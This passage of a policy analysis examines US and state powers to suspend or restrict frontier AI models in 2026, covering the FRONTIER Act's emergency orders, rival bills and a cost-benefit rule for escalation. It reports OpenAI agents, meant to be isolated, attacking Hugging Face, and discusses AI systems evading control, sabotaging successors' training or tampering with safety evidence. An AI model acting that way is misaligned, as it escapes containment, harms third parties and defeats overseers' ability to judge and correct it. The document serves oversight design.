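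The lack of a quick, binding restriction was more serious than the lack of coordination. By the time California sued, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack, none of these authorities had restricted a model or a test. OpenAI had paused some internal work in August and some of its training in September, but it set those limits itself and could decide when to lift them. If it had refused to pause, the states would have had to persuade a judge to order one under laws not written for AI, and the Commission would have had to argue that its powers covered a model still in testing.

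The states could fix part of this without new legislation by letting one office lead the investigation and share its findings, and by all asking for the same restriction with the same condition for lifting it. But to make that restriction binding within days, one of the states would need a legal power to issue a provisional order covering internal tests, with a court hearing soon afterwards.

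## What can the US government do, and what would proposed laws add?

In June 2026 the US federal government used export controls to make a frontier developer withdraw two models, but it published no standard that other developers could follow. Neither the EU nor any US state took such a step that year. The leading bill in Congress would replace such improvised measures with a formal power to issue emergency orders, but under the bill officials could do little about a dangerous model until the danger became extreme.

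### Federal action in 2026

The main federal actions had very different legal foundations.

| Action | Legal basis | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release, from June | Executive order; participation is voluntary | Access up to 30 days before release; other details are secret |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July | Export controls | None known |
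| Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A government request | None known |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary commitments | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Two laws on supply-chain risk | The wording of the laws |

According to *AI Regulation in Development* (2026), a review of the summer by the law firm Haug Partners, President Trump's administration largely left AI developers alone until 2 June, when Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models before release. It expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

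Much of the order concerned cyber defence. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the federal cybersecurity agency to help other agencies get defensive tools, potentially including frontier models. Early access would presumably also give agencies time to fix weaknesses before a model that could exploit them went on sale.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

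That description seems fair, because a developer is unlikely to treat a request as optional when the government has just made a rival withdraw its best models. Ayres and Braithwaite expected a severe sanction to encourage cooperation in roughly this way, but they also wanted the law to specify which offences could carry it.

Nobody outside the government can say what would lead it to block a model. In August, five Democratic senators complained that its standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The standards were still opaque in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also complains in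 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal legislation, that the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

The government could publish its thresholds, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes what makes a reactor finding yellow or red. It could reasonably keep the test questions secret, because a detailed account of a dangerous test could help an attacker. Without published thresholds, a developer cannot tell which safeguard to improve, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

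### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

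These deadlines are in an awkward order because companies must hire auditors before there are common standards to audit against. Auditors could start by checking each company against its own rules, but a company can make those easy to follow. The audits could still produce useful evidence if the auditors have enough access and can report their findings to someone other than management. There is no known penalty for missing a deadline, though after June a company might reasonably fear the Commerce Department's response.

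### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully respond this way. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was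 itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern is reasonable, since a military that depends on a model would want to know whether its supplier could change how the model behaves. But almost every developer that updates its own models can do this, so the ability does little to explain why the Pentagon singled out a company that had asked for limits.

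A supply-chain designation is also a poor tool for making AI safer. It can drive away a developer's customers, but it does not require safeguards or restrict dangerous uses. The dispute may make safety oversight harder, because companies have less reason to share alarming test results with a government they think uses security powers to win arguments.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

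Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a federal power over models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill grew out of a broader draft they released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

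Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement.

An order would not have to stop all work on a model. It could instead restrict:

- certain users, for example by denying hacking tools to customers whose identity the developer has not checked
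- certain purposes, such as letting the model search for software flaws but not exploit them
- certain channels, such as blocking downloads of the model while leaving a monitored online version available
- use without a particular safeguard, such as running hacking tests on a network with an internet connection

The last option would have suited the Hugging Face case well. The state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop a whole class of hacking tests, whereas the secretary could have limited a ban to the tests that OpenAI had not properly isolated. The bill also explicitly covers internal use, so it would have avoided the kind of doubt that exists about whether the EU's powers reach an unreleased model.

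The procedure has five stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary explains why in writing and offers the chance promptly after issuing the order.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.
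4. The secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
5. The secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The deadlines put pressure on both sides. If a developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing, the decision may not come until day 40, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A second provisional order covering the same activity would need materially different facts. A developer that asks sooner can make the provisional order end sooner, because it also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer asks on day 2 and the secretary decides on day 20, the order ends by day 27 unless a final one replaces it.

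Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the imminent risk. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the activity would no longer be imminently dangerous. The secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to end an order. These rules give developers an incentive to fix the problem quickly, an incentive that was missing from the government's public handling of Anthropic's models in June.

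Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains substantially on the original's outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by altering the model slightly.

Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, so a developer that ignored a 90-day order could owe up to $900 million for a single continuing violation. The arithmetic of the repeated game suggests that even this might not deter a company that expected one release to decide its future. But under section 8, people who wilfully violate an order, or direct others to do so, could also face up to ten years in prison. That may deter executives more than a fine on their company would.

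### Hearings, courts and the president

The secretary would have to give the developer the information on which a provisional order is based and show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the Commerce Department would be judging its own decision.

Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore hold back a release for 45 days and then let the order lapse without any judge considering the evidence. This rule would stop developers from using litigation to delay an urgent restriction, but it requires a good deal of trust in the secretary. The secretary would have to notify congressional committees within three days of any order, which provides some protection, though a committee could not lift the order.

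The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible. The order would remain in force unless the court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to officials under this standard, so the department's own hearing would be the developer's main chance to contest the facts.

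Section 8 would also require the rest of the federal government, including the president, to use this procedure for any restriction on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department had given that reason for acting against Anthropic in June, it would have had to tell the company what would end the restriction.

Officials could still avoid the procedure by saying that a model threatened national security in some less immediate way. The ban on other methods would then not apply, and they could go back to export controls. Oddly, a developer would have the clearest legal protection when its model was most dangerous. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would probably also fall outside section 8, because the government did not base it on the kind of immediate danger that the section covers.

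### What officials could do before an emergency

The threshold for an emergency order is high. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. If a model helped criminals commit 500 separate frauds of $10 million each, the damage would total $5 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold.

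The bill doesn't make clear how soon the harm must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" seems to apply to the risk, not the harm. For example, a model that could help a biologist build a dangerous virus over the next year poses a risk today, although nobody could die for months. On a broad reading, the secretary could act immediately, but a developer's lawyers would argue that nothing is imminent until somebody starts building the virus. Congress could settle this by saying that the harm need not be close if waiting would make it much harder to prevent.

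Below this threshold, officials would have more power over a developer's conduct than over a hazard. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes further civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the bill's assessment rules. If a developer broke either set of rules, the US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. For example, if a developer's framework prohibited releasing a model without a certain test, a judge could enforce that prohibition.

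A developer that keeps its promises but has a dangerous model is harder to deal with. Under proposed legislation, companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as releases. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident.

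But if the assessor found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would mainly have to describe what it planned to do. It would have 14 days to do so, and the assessor would have another seven to judge the plans. The bill sets no penalty for refusing to make a recommended repair. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill part of the gap. Otherwise, an official who agreed with the assessor could not restrict the model until the danger was imminent and catastrophic.

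The bill also gives officials weak powers to investigate. The under secretary could not subpoena witnesses, send government inspectors into a company or demand a model for government tests. The EU's evaluators have much stronger rights of access. Federal officials would depend on reports from developers and from auditors and assessors hired by the developers.

Early warnings might come too late. The bill would require every frontier developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred, but it does not define "loss of control". A developer that misread an early sign, as OpenAI did with its agents' message board, could say in good faith that it had nothing to report. An outside inspector who saw the message board might have asked more questions.

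An assessor that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to respond. Congress could adapt the default rule for failing banks by requiring the secretary either to issue an order within a few days of a referral or to publish reasons for not doing so.

The assessors would also be in place much later than the emergency power in Section 8, which has no such delay. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. Even if the under secretary met the deadline and licensed an assessor immediately, those developers might not have one until about 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, the secretary could stop models without the assessors who are supposed to explain when to do so.

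All these powers apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and section 8 would not cover it.

### Rival proposals

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a simpler law, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, on 21 July as part of a larger package. The bill would create the first federal requirement for access to models before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The table compares the bill with section 8 and ARI's blueprint.

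| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Warner's bill | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release without giving the National Security Agency (NSA) access 21 days earlier | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of commerce | Attorney general, after a referral from the federal standards institute | Senior officials whose posts the law names |
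| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No power to suspend a model | 72 hours, or longer if the government petitions a court |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | At least $100,000 a day | For Congress to set |
| Review | Department hearing, then a court after a final order | Seven days to comply before enforcement | Fast court ruling, then an appeal |

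Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA a model and its weights. The NSA could offer security guidance, but following it would be voluntary, and the developer could release the model after 21 days whatever the tests had found. A developer that failed to provide access could avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and handing it over within seven days of receiving notice.

The bill would not cover models in internal use, so it would not have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But its definition of a frontier model is better than the FRONTIER Act's. It is based on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, so a dangerous model would not be exempt just because its developer used less computing power. A new board of government and outside experts would work out how to measure that performance.

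Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, backed a similar bill in September. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The two senators and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a vote, but a Republican objection blocked it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A duty to share models would give the government more information, but officials would also need the power to act on it.

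Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision overriding some state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

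Whether a court should approve an order before or after it takes effect depends on how much harm would come from delaying a necessary order and how much from imposing an unnecessary one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each day of causing a catastrophe and a court needs ten days to rule. If the model remains in use until the ruling, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If officials are instead wrong about the danger, and a suspension costs the developer $20 million a day, a 72-hour order costs it $60 million and a 45-day order costs it $900 million.

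ARI's approach limits both problems reasonably well. An emergency order would take effect at once, but the government would have to go to court within 72 hours to keep it in force. The order would continue while the court considered it, but would lapse after a fixed period without a ruling. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Three days is very little time to prepare a technical case, however, so officials might hesitate to issue an order even when they should. Congress could allow a week instead and still bring in a judge much sooner than section 8 would.

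The blueprint also provides more steps short of an emergency order. Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices from the start, an arrangement based on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Incident reports or whistleblowers could prompt a special examination. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would pause until they resolved the dispute.

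This would close much of the hazard-based gap in the FRONTIER Act, because the regulator could require better safeguards before a catastrophe became imminent. But it would be much harder to carry out, because the government would need enough experts to examine every covered developer. ARI admits that the government might eventually need private assessors to help with the workload. Automatically pausing a project during a dispute could also give the regulator too much leverage unless disputes were resolved quickly.

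### Prospects after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The current bills will expire when this Congress ends that month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

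Stronger powers have some support in both parties. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make deployment conditional on a federal evaluation, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. The bill would create a true licensing model, because a developer would have to satisfy the government before deploying, whereas under section 8 the government has to justify stopping the developer.

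A separate group of Senate negotiators considered a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary of commerce could have asked developers to prove that they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft also included a power to block unsafe models. Asking for proof would have been a useful step below a ban, because a developer's failure to explain its safeguards would have alerted officials to a problem before anyone had to show that a disaster was near. But the talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

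Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published six principles for a federal law the following week. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Continuous testing would give officials more current information than the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports, which could easily miss a model that a developer trained and began using internally between assessments.

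State laws are likely to be a major point of dispute. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements for AI developers, so it would displace most of what California, New York and Illinois have just enacted. States could still enforce general laws, and California could probably continue a case like its unfair-competition suit against OpenAI. ARI would let federal compliance replace a state requirement only where the federal rule was at least as protective. That seems safer while federal officials are learning to use a new power, because a state could still demand information that the federal government had failed to obtain.

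Trump might also object to section 8. The administration can currently ask a developer to hold back a model, or use export controls to force it to, without publishing its criteria. If he signed the FRONTIER Act, the administration would have to meet deadlines, give written reasons and eventually face court review whenever its stated concern was an imminent catastrophe.

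## When should an overseer skip the lower steps?

An overseer should skip the lower steps when trying a mild one first would expose people to more expected harm than a stronger one would cause. Gradual escalation depends on having time to act again if a mild step fails. An inspector who warns a nursing home can return next month and fine it if nothing has changed. With a dangerous AI model, the worst harm may happen before the overseer can take a second step.

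### Harm that leaves no time for a warning

Some AI harms could happen faster than an overseer can complete one step. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a letter giving OpenAI two weeks to reply would not have stopped it.

Other harms would be permanent. If a thief copies a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, no order can retrieve the copies. A virus that a model helped to design would keep spreading after the developer withdrew the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, also covers a slower danger. AI systems that do much of a developer's work could manipulate the training of their successors, or tamper with the evidence the developer uses to judge whether those successors are safe.

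*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank regulation to AI models in internal use. A central bank can stop a financial panic by lending enough money, but Mehta points out that nobody has an equivalent tool for an AI system that has escaped control and spread.

Evidence of danger may also arrive late, as it did with failing banks, whose capital fell only after their loans had gone bad. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had once noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. An outside overseer with less data would probably notice even later. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a clean record for one model would be weak evidence about the next.

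These are strong reasons not to require overseers to always start at the lowest step. A range of steps is still useful, since holding back one release is easier to justify on thin evidence than closing a company. The same reasons also suggest treating irreversible decisions differently. Even a developer with a perfect record should need approval before publishing the weights of a model that may be dangerous. It could offer the same model online with less formality, since it could withdraw the model if monitoring revealed a problem.

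### Separate scales for conduct and hazard

An overseer needs to know how dangerous a model is and how far to trust its developer, and it can't infer much about one from the other. The table shows a suitable response for each combination.

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative developer | Advice and a date for the repair | A hold on the release or limits on internal use until the safeguard works, with no penalty |
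| Uncooperative developer | An outside auditor, and penalties that rise until the developer complies; the model stays in use | Immediate suspension and inspectors on site, with a separate decision about penalties |

If a developer sends in an incomplete record of a minor test, then apologises and offers the missing pages, a reminder is enough. If it refuses for the third time to hand them over, the overseer should send an auditor and start fining the developer, but has no reason to take a harmless model away from its users. If a test shows that the model could design a biological weapon, the release has to wait, however honest the developer has been.

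With only one scale, an overseer would probably be too gentle with an honest developer of a dangerous model. It might also end a restriction for the wrong reason. Dismissing a dishonest manager could justify lifting a penalty, but it would not make the model less dangerous.

Mehta proposes estimating the hazard roughly by multiplying the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. Suppose a model has an autonomy score of 0.5. While a few researchers use it, its reach is 0.02, and the product of the two scores is 0.01. If the developer then connects it to most of the company's software, its reach rises to 0.4 and the product to 0.2. The estimated hazard has grown twentyfold, although nobody has retrained the model or broken a rule.

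A completely isolated model would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. That seems wise, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta would also impose stricter controls on models that have had little independent testing. An hour of testing with full access to a model would count five times as much as one with access only to its answers. These weights are placeholders, and developers would have an incentive to manipulate every score, so Mehta recommends standard scoring tables and outside audits.

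### A rule for choosing the first step

Suppose an overseer can either suspend a model now or first give the developer 30 days to repair a safeguard. Let *q* be the chance of severe harm during those 30 days, *L* the cost of that harm, *s* the chance that the milder step is enough, and *C* the cost of a suspension.

Suspending the model now costs *C*. Trying the milder step first costs *qL* in expected harm, plus (1 − *s*)*C* because the overseer will still have to suspend the model if the step fails. The milder step is worth trying first when

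*qL* + (1 − *s*)*C* < *C*, which simplifies to *qL* < *sC*.

With invented figures of *q* = 1%, *s* = 70% and *C* = $300 million, the break-even loss is 0.7 × $300 million / 0.01, or $21 billion. The overseer should try the milder step if the harm would cost less than that, and suspend the model at once if it would cost more.

Across 100 similar cases, suspending every model immediately costs $30 billion. Trying the milder step first leads to only 30 suspensions, which cost $9 billion. This saves $21 billion, but one of the 100 trials ends in disaster.

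The rule assumes that a suspension prevents the harm completely and costs the same now or later. It also assumes that the milder step costs nothing and doesn't reduce the danger while the overseer waits. Finally, it treats a loss of $100 billion as 100 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. An overseer that gives extra weight to mass deaths or permanent damage should suspend sooner. If the developer can switch on a partial safeguard on the first day, the overseer can wait longer.

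The chance of harm, *q*, will usually be the hardest figure to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Chance of severe harm during the trial | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $210 billion |
| 1% | $21 billion |
| 10% | $2.1 billion |
| Equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% | about $4.2 billion |

In the last row, the average chance of harm is 5.05%. An overseer that settled on 1% as a compromise between the two estimates would set the break-even loss five times too high. This kind of uncertainty is therefore a reason to act earlier. But someone has to show why 10% is a serious possibility, because otherwise an overseer could use any alarming guess to justify a suspension.

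The developer's conduct affects *s*, and the hazard affects *q* and *L*. If the developer has ignored earlier requests and *s* is only 20%, the break-even loss falls from $21 billion to $6 billion. If the overseer is certain that the developer will comply, the break-even loss rises to $30 billion. For losses above $30 billion, waiting 30 days with the model in use is not justified even with that certainty.

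Shortening the trial may be better than skipping it. If the danger is spread evenly over the 30 days, a five-day trial carries a risk of about 0.17%, and the break-even loss rises to about $125 billion. But *s* may fall, because some repairs take longer than five days.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

Developers have already named some of the abilities that would make a model more dangerous, which gives overseers a starting point for estimating *q* in some cases. Anthropic published the first safety framework with capability thresholds in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

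Anthropic's current thresholds, like OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking, are triggers for hazard-based escalation. A model reaches one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons. Other thresholds cover AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage and systems that automate research.

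Crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. In its 2024 policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. When AI automates its research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, test its safeguards more rigorously and publish reports on the risk. It promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main rivals can make a strong case that their models are safe.

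Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is fair, but it means that an outside overseer needs the power to make a developer stop.

Management also controls much of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people judge whether each risk report is adequate and what the company should do about it. In April 2026, the Trust gained the right to demand an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. The board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on how little its models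 add to risks that other AI systems already create.

Anthropic revised its thresholds in April, May and July 2026. The July version changed the threshold for automated research. The company now considers it met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, meaning that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve about 81-fold in a year to qualify. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

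Anthropic wanted the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is weaker evidence of that. But the change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date outside reviewers examined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not quite crossed the threshold.

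On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Using forecasts is sensible when measurements lag, and the declaration suggests that Anthropic had not changed the wording to avoid the threshold. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

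A public overseer could read such evidence under a duty of secrecy. It could also let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but require the overseer's approval for any change that loosens one. The developer could still correct a badly written definition, but it could not loosen a threshold on its own just as a model was approaching it.

### How long a step may take

An overseer also has to set deadlines that suit the pace of AI progress. METR measures a model's abilities by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to several procedures.

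| Procedure | Length | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days | 1.1 times |
| METR's analysis of Anthropic's data | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| An undercapitalised bank's plan and its supervisor's ruling | 105 days | 1.9 times |
| The longest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 3.2 times |

A model's capabilities stay the same while an overseer holds it back, but the developer may finish a stronger model in the meantime. A safeguard that both sides agreed on in January may therefore be inadequate by July.

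The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although one kind of error could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Progress on ordinary work looks slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast lengths of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

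How quickly an overseer should escalate probably depends on the hazard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures but cautioned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Hacking is easy to check, because an attack either works or fails, so an overseer should expect rapid progress there. It could allow more time where the danger depends on work that is harder to check, such as running a laboratory.

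There is also evidence that AI development has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

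Mehta suggests basing reviews on trends over weeks to a few quarters, but tightening controls at once after a dangerous test result. An overseer could give each step a fixed end date and reconsider it sooner if the developer finishes a much stronger model or gives an existing one wider access. Setting the end date too early wastes some staff time, but that is usually a smaller mistake than relying on a safeguard built for an older model.

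Anthropic has tried a short, automatic step of its own. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A waiting period doesn't depend on anyone finding a danger first. But two weeks is much less time than METR needed, and the company can shorten the wait at any time.

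### The case against acting early

An overseer that acts early will usually seem to have been wrong. In the example with a 1% chance of harm, 99 of every 100 trials would have passed without a disaster, so the same share of immediate suspensions would look unnecessary afterwards. Developers would publicise every one, and politicians might take away the power to suspend before it had prevented a disaster.

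A provisional order makes these false alarms cheaper. The suspension in the example lasts 15 days and costs $20 million a day. If the overseer could settle the matter with a three-day order and an urgent test, the cost would fall from $300 million to $60 million and the break-even loss from $21 billion to $4.2 billion, so early action would be justified against much smaller dangers. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last up to 45 days, so a secretary who wanted this saving would have to end them as soon as the tests were complete.

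Suspensions also deprive people of useful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress but also described a father who died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and proposed legal speed limits instead.

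Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, but the cost is real, and *C* should include users' losses as well as the developer's. If hospitals and laboratories relied on a model so heavily that suspending it cost $3 billion, the break-even loss in the example would be $210 billion. Blocking only the dangerous function would often be better. The worry about rivals also applies much more to stopping all development than to holding one model for a few weeks.

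Governments may misuse a power to act on suspicion. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on developers' progress, demand secret access to their models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again with current evidence, and court review lets the developer challenge it. Mehta would also limit by law what officials may do with the information, and make the system lapse unless the legislature renews it. These safeguards would make each misuse more public and harder to prolong, but they would not stop a determined government with a compliant court.

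The most troublesome objection is that developers may stop looking for dangers or reporting them if a report leads to a suspension. Suppose reporting a danger brings a suspension costing *C*. A developer that hides the danger has a chance *d* of being caught, in which case it faces both the suspension and a penalty *F*. Reporting is cheaper when *C* < *d*(*C* + *F*), or *F* > *C*(1 − *d*)/*d*. If *C* is $300 million, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 billion when the overseer would discover 20% of hidden dangers, and $300 million when it would discover half.

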